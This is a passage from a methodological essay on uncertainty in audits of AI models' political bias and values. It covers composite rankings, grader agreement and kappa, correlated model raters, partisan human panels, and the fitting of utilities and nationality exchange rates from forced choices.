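Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined several instruments into one ranking. The study covered 20 chat models and used four methods:

- comparing the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress
- having GPT-4o mini classify their policy recommendations as left, centrist or right
- having GPT-4o mini rate how positively they wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists
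- giving them three political questionnaires, ten times each

All four methods put the chat models left of centre on average. Because the methods differ so much, their agreement is stronger evidence of the direction of the bias than agreement among similar questionnaires would be. Rozado also included one model trained to be left-wing and one trained to be right-wing, and all four methods placed them on the intended sides. Results from the vocabulary method also had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of news outlets' political leaning.

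For the ranking, Rozado converted each result x to a z-score,

z = (x − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models on that method, and then averaged the four z-scores with equal weight. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B came out as the least biased chat model and its Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most biased. The ranking has no error bars.

Suppose a model's four z-scores are −0.7, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.9. Their average is 0.1, the same as for a model that scores 0.1 on every method. If the methods are four independent measurements of one quantity, the standard uncertainty of the first model's average is 0.70/√4, or 0.35. With only four values, the coverage factor for 95 percent is 3.2, so the result is 0.1 ± 1.1. One unit on this scale is one standard deviation between models, so the interval could include most of the ranking. If the methods measure different things, the interval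 has no clear meaning, and the average doesn't show that the model leans in different directions on different methods, for example one way in its vocabulary and the other way on questionnaires.

Questionnaires placed the base models in Rozado's study near the centre, while the other three methods placed them slightly to the left. Rozado suspects that incoherent answers added noise to the questionnaire scores, which would make the difference a measurement error. It could also be a real difference between how the models answer questions and how they write prose. The composite score is calculated the same way in either case.

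The four methods are not independent. The vocabulary analysis used the same texts as the two classifications, and GPT-4o mini did both classifications. If GPT-4o mini misclassifies neutral prose as left-wing, two of the four scores shift left. Levenson and colleagues suggest combining related methods into one result before comparing it with the rest. Treating the three text-based methods as one would raise the questionnaires' weight from a quarter to a half and might reorder the models. Rozado acknowledges that a different mixture of methods could produce a different ranking.

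A composite can still be useful if its makers present it as an index. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not correlate, and doctors don't treat differences between them as measurement error. In an index of political bias, the list of methods and their weights would likewise be part of the definition, and the budget would cover only the uncertainty of each component.

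## How much do raters disagree, and does their disagreement count as error?

A grader's mistakes affect the score, and adding more questions does not remove them. In Rozado's ranking, for example, one small model classified the texts for two of the four methods. An auditor can find out how much the choice of grader affects the score by having another grader grade the same answers, as Anthropic did in its November 2025 audit.

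### Six models and three graders

Anthropic gave six models its 1,350 pairs of requests, which covered nine types of task, such as arguing a case, writing a persuasive essay and telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded the answers. The main score is the percentage of pairs it judged even-handed, meaning that both requests got answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

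| Model | Even-handed pairs | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 0.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 1.3 |

The last column is √(p(1 − p)/1350), where p is the score. By this formula, the three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet has a standard error of 0.8 points. The gap is almost four times its standard error, so a reader who considered only sampling error would conclude that the two models differ, yet Anthropic describes the top four models as similar.

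The formula treats all pairs as independent, although there are nine on each topic. If grades on the same topic have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 8r, and the gap stops being significant once r exceeds about 0.34. But all six models answered the same requests, so a paired comparison could be more precise than this calculation. Sampling error alone therefore doesn't clearly justify treating 94 and 97 percent as equal.

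The models also ran in different configurations. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt had recently gained instructions on even-handedness. Anthropic has found that these system prompts can appreciably change the score.

To check its grader, Claude Sonnet, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a subsample. Sonnet agreed with Opus on 94 percent of even-handedness judgements and with GPT-5 on 92 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time.

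These percentages are less impressive than they look because most pairs pass. The six scores average 89.5 percent, and two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree 81.2 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieve. If all six models contributed equally to the subsample, kappa for Sonnet and GPT-5 is

(0.92 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.57

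The agreement rate also limits how far a new grader can move the average score. Sonnet and GPT-5 disagreed on 8 percent of pairs. If GPT-5 passed all of the disputed pairs, the average would rise by 8 points, and if each grader passed half of them, it would not change. If one grader passed five of every eight disputed pairs and the other passed the remaining three, the average would move by 2 points, which is most of the gap between Gemini and Sonnet.

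Anthropic also correlated the scores that different graders gave to the models.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Acknowledging opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concludes that the results do not depend strongly on the grader, which is fair for the contrast between Llama 4 and the rest, but the correlations provide little evidence about the top four. Llama 4 accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the even-handedness scores, so a high correlation mostly means that both graders scored it lowest. With six models, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.2 to 0.98. The GPT-5 check used only 250 prompts, and even with 250 pairs per model, a three-point gap would be 1.6 standard errors.

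### Why the graders differed on Llama 4

The graders disagreed most about even-handedness when rating Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed the disputed pairs by hand and found two kinds that Claude failed but GPT-5 sometimes passed. In the first, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying that the issue is complex and that people disagree. In the second, both sides got real help, but one essay was clearly more persuasive.

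Both graders had the same rubric, so they mostly disagree about what "even-handed" means. A more detailed rubric could specify whether equal persuasiveness is required. Until then, the difference between the graders is definitional uncertainty, and it affects some models much more than others.

Anthropic also derived the two models' grades differently. For Sonnet, it compared the probability the model assigned to a verdict with a threshold. GPT-5's probabilities were unavailable, so Anthropic used its written verdict and could not match the two thresholds exactly. A stricter threshold lowers every score, even when two graders assign the same probabilities to every pair.

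In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for grading with their own models, which may miss biases they share with the models being tested. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own models. Sonnet scored Gemini and Grok higher than itself, but that does not rule out a small advantage for Claude.

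Later scores from the same audit are just as close together. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, without error bars. Sonnet's rise from 94 to 96 is 2.4 standard errors if sampling is the only source of uncertainty. A change of grader or system prompt between the two audits could produce the same rise without any change in the model. Anthropic reports in a system card that its later Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models generally perform similarly to their predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

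### Agreement on order and agreement on level

Two graders can rank answers in the same order even if one gives higher marks throughout. *Poli-Bias* reports separate figures for agreement on order and agreement on marks. It uses hypothetical scenarios in which one country attacks another, such as by bombing an apartment building, and a second version of each with the countries' names swapped. Seven open-weight models analysed both versions. A grader then compared each model's two answers on five dimensions, including loaded language and the assignment of blame, and scored each dimension from 0 for equal treatment to 3 for a significant inconsistency, giving a total between 0 and 15.

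Claude Opus 4.5 was the main grader, and GLM-4.7, a model from another developer, graded the same pairs again. The researchers measured agreement with two versions of the intraclass correlation:

order = V(pairs) / (V(pairs) + V(rest))

level = V(pairs) / (V(pairs) + V(graders) + V(rest))

V(pairs) is the variance between answer pairs, V(graders) is the variance between the graders' average marks, and V(rest) is the remaining disagreement. If one grader gives three pairs 1, 3 and 5 points and another gives them 3, 5 and 7, they agree perfectly on order, but their agreement on level is 0.67.

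Agreement between the graders Claude and GLM-4.7 was 0.89 on order and 0.74 on level, which implies that a constant offset accounts for about two-thirds of the variance from their disagreement. GLM-4.7 scored every model between 1.5 and 2.2 points higher than Claude did. Claude's scores for the seven models ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, so changing the grader can move a model's score by about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Yet the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.93), and 19 of 21 experimental comparisons led to the same conclusion under both graders.

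Two human annotators also graded 50 of the pairs without seeing the models' marks. Their marks fell between the two models', about 0.3 points per dimension above Claude's and 0.5 below GLM-4.7's. Half of the 50 were pairs on which the models disagreed most, so the gaps are probably smaller on typical pairs. On the randomly chosen half, Claude's weighted kappa with the annotators was 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the two annotators.

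The offset matters mainly for a model's absolute score. If the right level is equally likely to be anywhere between two graders' scores that are 1.8 points apart, the auditor would report the midpoint with a standard uncertainty of 0.9/√3, or about 0.5 points.

A single grader is also less consistent than repeating the same test suggests. When Claude graded the same material twice, the marks were almost the same (0.99 on the stricter measure). But when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, the total stayed the same for only 44 percent of pairs and changed by 0.8 points on average. They therefore graded every pair in both orders and used the mean.

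### A baseline from harmless rewording

Any two long answers differ somewhat, and a grader that looks for inconsistencies will find some. To measure this effect, *Poli-Bias* kept the countries the same and changed only the opening of the prompt, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". The grader then compared the new answer with the original. Only 7 percent of these pairs scored zero. The table gives the average scores for scenarios about countries in real disputes.

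| Change to the prompt | Claude's marks | GLM-4.7's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reworded | 2.54 | 3.94 |
| Countries swapped | 3.78 | 5.56 |
| Difference | 1.24 | 1.62 |

By Claude's marks, about two-thirds of the apparent bias would occur even if the countries stayed the same. Subtracting that baseline also removes most of the offset between the graders, which falls from 1.8 points on swapped countries to 0.4 on the difference. Chemists similarly run a blank sample through an instrument and subtract the reading.

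The difference is only partly political. In Claude's ratings, swapping fictional countries, or real ones with no recent conflict, added 0.57 points to the baseline. The remaining 0.67 points depend on the countries being in a real dispute.

Anthropic did not report how often its grader fails paired prompts that differ only in harmless wording. If that rate were 4 percent, a perfectly even-handed model would score 96 percent. Without knowing the rate, readers can't tell how much of the gap between a score of 94 percent and 100 percent is bias.

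The grader's own views about a country are another possible source of error. *Poli-Bias* tested for this by replacing the country names in the answers with "Country X" and "Country Y". Claude's marks fell by 0.25 points for countries in real disputes and by 0.05 for fictional ones, so knowing the countries had little effect on the total. It had more effect on which side Claude judged to be favoured. In the cases where Claude named a favoured country, it chose Israel 78 percent of the time with the names visible and 50 percent with them hidden. *Poli-Bias* could not determine whether this difference came from prejudice or from a legitimate use of knowledge that the masking had removed.

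### Nine graders with the same blind spots

A panel of language models can agree and still be wrong, because models that learned from overlapping text can share a mistake. No statistic calculated from their scores alone can reveal it. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. The models agreed closely, with each one's scores having an average correlation between 0.85 and 0.90 with those of the others, but Gara describes the result as "nine correlated readings".

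The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n graders has errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent graders it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent graders:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine graders and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 9/7.4, or about 1.2.

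| Correlation of errors | Three graders are worth | Nine graders are worth | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each grader's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging nine graders reduces it to 0.7 when their errors are independent, but only to 1.8 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. An auditor who divides by √9 in the correlated case would understate the uncertainty by a factor of 2.7.

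In the formula, ρ is the correlation between graders' errors, not between their scores. Two graders with unrelated errors can still have correlated scores, because both would place a religious party far from a secular one when the parties really differ. To estimate ρ, an auditor has to subtract a reference, such as the average mark from a human panel, from each grader's scores and correlate the remainders. Any error in the reference appears in every remainder and inflates the estimate of ρ, so the reference has to be accurate.

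Gara has not yet collected human scores, but a small pilot suggests that errors shared across models could be large. When one model rescored 117 items from party documents instead of memory, its scores moved by 3.7 points on average, while the typical gap between different models was about 2 points.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that models agree with each other more often than people do. The models may follow the rubric more carefully or they may make the same mistakes, and the agreement rates are consistent with both explanations.

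### Correcting a percentage for the grader's errors

If an auditor knows how often the grader is wrong, the score can be corrected. Let p be the true share of even-handed pairs. The grader passes a share a of the even-handed pairs and wrongly passes a share b of the uneven ones. The observed score q is then

q = ap + b(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a is 0.97 and b is 0.20. These error rates are invented, but the scores below are from Anthropic's audit.

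| Observed score | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.77 / 0.77 | 100% |
| 94% | 0.74 / 0.77 | 96% |
| 66% | 0.46 / 0.77 | 60% |

A grader that makes mistakes in both directions pushes high and low scores towards each other, so correcting for its errors stretches the scale. An observed score of 98 percent would become 101 percent after the correction. If chance can't explain the excess over 100 percent, the assumed error rates must be wrong.

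The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the auditor estimated the error rates from 300 pairs known to be even-handed and 50 known to be uneven. The standard uncertainties are then 1.0 point for a and 5.7 points for b. For the model with an observed 94 percent, a contributes 1.2 points to the uncertainty of the corrected score and b only 0.3, because so few of that model's pairs are uneven. Sampling contributes 0.8, and the root sum of squares is 1.5 points, more than twice the 0.6 in the first table.

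When the auditor compares two models, the uncertainty about a and b largely cancels if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both models' answers. The dispute over Llama 4 is a reason to check the grader's error rate on each model. Graders may misjudge evasive answers more often than direct ones, and some models give more evasive answers than others.

A harder problem is where the "known" labels come from. Human graders in Anthropic's exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

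(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85

The estimated error rate is about 8 percent per person, so one person's labels are too unreliable to establish that a grader misses only 3 percent of even-handed pairs. A majority vote of three such people would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. But this calculation assumes that every pair has a correct label, which people sometimes get wrong. If they disagree because they have different ideas of fairness, a majority vote only shows which idea is more common on the panel.

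### Ten thousand American raters

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived bias, which does not require correct labels. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 per person (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

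The respondents compared two anonymous answers at a time. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that they said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and in which direction. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. Respondents saw that slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Respondents saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21.

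Harrison reports that Republicans and Democrats both saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, which is more agreement than one might expect. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans perceived a stronger slant.

In Free Systems, Hall describes a second round from late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents in every major model, but Democrats still saw some in three of the five. xAI had ranked second to OpenAI in the spring, but its Grok was now the most left-leaning. Google's models were the most neutral in both rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the most balanced model in a later test by The Washington Post, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

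Language models cannot yet replace these raters. Hall and his colleagues found that models' judgements of slant often differ from the public's. In an audit of perceived bias, that difference is the grading model's error, however well the model follows its rubric.

### Should partisan disagreement be averaged away?

An auditor has good reasons to treat a rater's party as a source of error, as JCGM's checklist does with an observer's personal bias. Raters from both parties read the same text, and if the auditor wants to know what the text contains, the reader's party should not matter. The broad agreement between the parties also suggests that they are reacting to something in the text. For example, one answer that people rated as left-leaning argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, an omission that anyone can check. Supporters of both parties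 and independents also rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted, so they all seem to want unslanted answers, even if they disagree about which answers those are. On this view, an auditor should recruit equal numbers of raters from each party and average their ratings.

Hall, however, argues that contested political questions have no ground truth, and that trust depends on how users perceive the answers. If perception is the quantity being measured, a Republican who sees slant is not making an error. The average rating also depends on who is on the panel, so it can change with the electorate even if the model's answers stay the same.

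An average can also hide disagreement between the parties, which may be the most important part of the result. Suppose Republicans and Democrats both rate model A at −0.10, but Republicans rate model B at −0.25 and Democrats rate it at +0.05. With equal weights, both models score −0.10. As with Barmettler's two instruments, an error bar that covered the gap between the parties' ratings would make model B's slant look poorly known, even though each party may have a clear opinion of it.

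Perception is a limited measure of bias because, as Hall concedes, people may see a factually correct answer as biased and a wrong but neutral-sounding one as fair. He and his colleagues chose questions that depend mainly on values, so this is less of a problem for their study than it would be for an audit of answers about vaccines or election results.

The choice therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that an answer leaves out one side's main arguments, the raters' party is an influence quantity, and the auditor should use a balanced panel with precise instructions. If the claim is that Americans see the model as slanted, the difference between the parties is part of the result, and the auditor should publish a score for each party.

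More precise instructions can also show how much of a disagreement comes from vague wording. When Gara added written definitions to the scales, the average gap between two of the models fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, so most of the gap remained. One of the widest splits concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government and then took power. On a scale from opposing to supporting the regime, five models placed it at −9 or −10 and four between +7 and +8, so the mean of about −2 matched no model's rating. The models agreed on the facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the old government or the new one.

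Partisan raters can agree on every word in an answer and still differ over which omissions matter. Adding raters makes the estimate of that difference more precise but does not reduce the difference itself. The scatter among supporters of the same party does average out, so an auditor can enter it in the budget as an ordinary Type A uncertainty. With thousands of respondents, it will usually be one of the smallest entries.

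## Are measurements of a model's values any more stable than measurements of its politics?

Measurements of a model's values are mostly no more stable than measurements of its politics, and they share nearly all the same weaknesses. However, the order in which a model ranks very different outcomes is unusually steady. "Values" here covers more than party politics, including, for example, how a model weighs money against lives or which country's population its answers resemble.

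Researchers measure values in three main ways. In a cultural value survey, they give a model questions written for people, such as those in the World Values Survey, and compare its answers with those of a country's population. In a forced choice, they describe two outcomes or actions and make the model pick one. In the third and most ambitious method, they collect thousands of forced choices and fit a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the numbers predict the choices. Saying that a model "prefers" an outcome means only that it picks that outcome more often.

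### How researchers fit utilities

The method is older than computers. *How AI Systems Think About Education*, a 2026 study of models' educational preferences, traces it to the psychologist Thurstone's work of 1927. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a version in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

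P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means give 50 percent, and the probability rises towards 100 percent as the gap grows. The related Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of Φ.

σ describes how inconsistent the model's choices are, not the uncertainty of the utility. Collecting more answers would not shrink σ, but it would shrink the uncertainty of μ, which comes from the limited number of answers. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, compared 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, and asked about each pair 20 times, so each outcome appeared in roughly 700 answers.

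To estimate the uncertainty of μ, researchers often resample their data at random, refit the utilities many times and look at the spread. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) resamples the items 1,000 times. According to the paper, the resulting intervals treat the set of compared pairs as fixed, do not correct for order effects and do not include variation between training runs. They are as limited in scope as the usual error bar on a political score.

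Another problem is that the order of a decisive model's utilities can be much more certain than their spacing. Suppose two outcomes both have σ = 1. If their means are 3 apart, the model chooses the higher-ranked outcome with a probability of 98.3 percent, and if they are 5 apart, 99.98 percent. Twenty identical answers would be unsurprising in either case, so they establish which outcome ranks higher but provide little information about the distance between them. That distance has to be estimated from comparisons with outcomes in between.

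### Surveys and scenarios

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' survey answers stay stable when the format changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the direction of the four-point answer scale and had the models answer with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114, and the format changes often had a larger effect.

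This comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A country's average covers many people and can move by tiny amounts, but a model's answer to a question at temperature 0 can only change by whole options, each worth 0.33 on this scale. Moving one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions shifts the model's average by 0.114. Still, an auditor who claims that a model answers like people in Germany is comparing a model's answers with a country's average.

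The team also had models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in a pair had the same content but expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism.

| Change in the task | Effect across six cultural dimensions | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters instead of rating each one | 0.03 to 0.17 | 3 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.03 to 0.09 | 4 |
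| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.06 to 0.37 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.02 to 0.77 | 3 |

The effect sizes are only a rough guide. For the first and last rows, the published formula multiplies each condition's mean by its share of the sample before subtracting. This halves the true difference when the groups are the same size, and can produce an effect from identical means when they aren't. The significance tests are safer evidence that the format matters.

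Newer studies found more stability, especially with concrete scenarios. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each task. Scores on a 40-item value questionnaire varied by 9.3 percent of their mean, while decisions in described situations varied by only 2.5 percent. *GYROval* (2026), which also uses scenarios, reports that 90 to 97 percent of models' choices stayed the same when their reasoning mode was switched on or off. Changing the language mostly preserved the ranking and shifted the levels only slightly. In the same team's earlier study, which used single questions about attitudes, changing the language had affected results more than changing the model.

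Scenarios seem to make measurements more stable, but the results for the job letters still shifted, even though that was also a concrete task. This may be because the letters differed only in tone, which gave the models little reason to prefer one over the other.

Steady answers can also be uninformative. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) put survey questions to models in 30 wordings and divided each model's variation across wordings by the differences between models. Question F118, which asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, appeared stable by this measure, with a median ratio of 0.57, because four models, including GPT-4o, always gave the highest answer on the scale. The median is little evidence of whether the other models were stable. Some models also consistently refused certain questions, so the remaining answers are not a random sample.

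### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have coherent values, and that this coherence increases as models become more capable. Their fitted utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs held out from the fit, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that chose at random. Preference cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1 percent in the largest models.

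*Incoherent Values?* (2026) is less favourable. It gave models ladders of graded outcomes and found decisive choices that did not follow the ladder. A model might strongly prefer tier 5 to tier 3 but prefer tier 4 to tier 5. These choices form a consistent order (4, 5, 3), but not the intended one. Models follow simpler ladders much more closely. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998.

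The best-known result of *Utility Engineering* concerns nationality. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives,

U(N) = a ln N + b

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life.

This result is not limited to one run or model. In an online discussion of the paper, Mazeika reported nearly identical exchange rates across several runs. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models and found that only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian. But a systematic effect of the method would appear in all of these results, so repeating the measurements cannot settle what the exchange rates mean.

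Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, once on a four-point scale and once on a five-point scale that added a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale again produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison.

Other models also choose such options often. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about what they preferred, they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time.

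Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that "No preference" is what a model has learned to say, and that forcing a choice uncovers a real tendency. They had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Which view is right depends on whether the forced choices predict behaviour when nobody forces a choice. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* picked their highest-utility option in over 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But choosing a painting is very different from making a decision about human lives, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour.

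Until better evidence exists, an auditor should report the two formats separately, as with Barmettler's questionnaire and referenda. The report should state how often the model declines to choose and which way it leans when it is forced to choose.

Models may be able to express indifference even without a neutral option. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always picked option A, whichever item that was, but its choice did not depend on the order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always picking A means indifference, which becomes 50 percent when averaged over both orders. The evidence is good for that example, but *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) cautions that a near-even average can also come from a fixed habit of picking one position. In its test of aesthetic choices, the data could not distinguish the two explanations for a Claude Opus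 model. Publishing the results for each order separately would at least show readers where this ambiguity arises.

The wording of the choice also creates definitional uncertainty. The prompt presents both options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on what the model already assumes. A model that believes cancer has been cured would see little value in the news of a cure. Similarly, news that someone in Nigeria was saved from a terminal illness might imply something about Nigerian hospitals as well as about that person. The exchange rate could then include both, which would make it a poor measure of how much the model values a life.

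### The same choice inside a different task

In robustness checks, the utilities measured in *Utility Engineering* correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, different option labels and prompts full of unrelated software code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task for which the model makes the choice, which is more relevant to users. Five models each made 122,500 choices comparing 50 outcomes, some with no stated task and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

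The overall order hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the outcomes range from receiving a dollar to nuclear war, and almost any method would put those in the same order. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar tasks averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for Qwen. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

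The team compared this effect with the effects of ordinary prompt changes in a separate experiment, where models ranked 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task had a significant effect in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing had one in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce. These counts show how often an effect was detectable, not its size.

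*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt strengthened or suppressed preferences among things like cities, names and numbers by more than chance would explain.

Trhlik and colleagues also found that the prompt with no stated task, which earlier studies had used, gave some of the most unusual rankings, second only to the Reddit post. So an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in a newsroom can't assume that this prompt gives a typical answer. The researchers did not determine whether the task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the reader expects.

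### Why ratios are so uncertain

The ratio between two utilities changed far more than their order. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest ratio across the five tasks by the smallest, and the median quotient was 2.47. For the most extreme 5 percent of pairs, the quotient was at least 38 on average across models, and 155 for Mistral Small 4.

Part of the reason is that choices depend only on differences between utilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and moving it changes every ratio. The offset in OpenAI's scores distorts percentage changes in much the same way. Trhlik and colleagues set the zero at the outcome "no change".

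Suppose a fit gives these invented utilities, each with an independent standard uncertainty of 0.05.

| Outcome | Fitted utility | Relative uncertainty | Gain over "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 | 2.8% | 0.80 |
| B | 1.20 | 4.2% | 0.20 |
| No change | 1.00 | 5.0% | 0 |

A is worth R = 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as much as B. Errors in all three utilities affect this ratio. With u for the uncertainty of each utility and b for the gain from B, the standard uncertainty of the ratio is approximately

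u(R) = (u/b) × √(1 + R² + (R − 1)²) = (0.05/0.20) × √26 = 1.27

The relative uncertainty is 32 percent, although no utility was uncertain by more than 5 percent. Most of the increase comes from subtracting the reference, which makes B's gain small without reducing its error. If B's gain were 0.05, the same size as its uncertainty, the ratio could be almost anything, including negative. Outcomes close to "no change" probably account for many of the most extreme shifts.

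The nationality result has a different formula but a similar weakness. Suppose saving one Japanese life has a utility of 1.96, saving one American life has a utility of 1.50, and the slope a is 0.2 for both countries. The number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

N = e^((1.96 − 1.50)/0.2) = e^2.3 ≈ 10

If both utilities again have a standard uncertainty of 0.05, their difference has an uncertainty of 0.07. Dividing that by the slope gives the exponent an uncertainty of 0.35, or 0.71 with a coverage factor of 2. Since e^0.71 is about 2, the interval runs from 5 to 20 American lives, even if the slope is known exactly.

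The exponential also magnifies weak preferences. In the same example, if σ were 0.2 for every outcome, a model that chose to save one Japanese person over one American 70 percent of the time would have an exchange rate of 2.1 American lives to one Japanese life. Saying that the model picks the Japanese person 70 percent of the time when it has to choose describes the data with fewer assumptions and sounds much less alarming.

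### Which doubts are peculiar to values?

Most entries in a budget for a political score have a direct counterpart in a value measurement.

| Source of doubt | Political scores | Value measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and language | Often shift levels more than rankings | Similar, but larger for surveys than for some scenario tests |
| Context | Who seems to be asking | Also the task the model is doing |
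| Refusals | Remove some answers selectively | The same |
| No neutral option | Affects questionnaires such as the Political Compass | Can create a ranking where the model would otherwise choose "no preference" |
| Unstated baseline | Seldom matters for a statement of opinion | Changes what an outcome is worth |
| Ratios | Rarely reported | Can turn small errors into large ones |

Measurements of values and politics can be similarly sensitive to language. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* translated 18 forced-choice dilemmas into English and found that the choice probabilities of eight models changed by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six of each model's choices flipped. Claude Opus had weaker preferences than Claude Haiku in both languages, so, as with political scores, a comparison between models held even though the scores changed.

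Measurements of both politics and values can force a model to choose, but forced choices distort measurements of values more. A political questionnaire limits how much one arbitrary answer can change the score, and items that point in opposite directions partly cancel, but an exchange rate has no such limit. An auditor can usually defend a claim about broad order, such as that a model ranks saving lives above receiving money. To claim that the model values one life as much as ten others, the auditor needs to state a zero or baseline, report a result with a neutral option, and give an interval on a multiplicative scale.

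## How are the separate uncertainties combined into one statement?

An auditor can combine the standard uncertainties for each source of doubt using a formula metrologists call the law of propagation of uncertainty. For the 10 kg weight, the formula reduced to a root sum of squares because the errors were independent and each one shifted the result by exactly its own size. Errors in bias scores often violate one or both conditions.

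### The propagation law

The starting point is an equation for the result y in terms of its inputs:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

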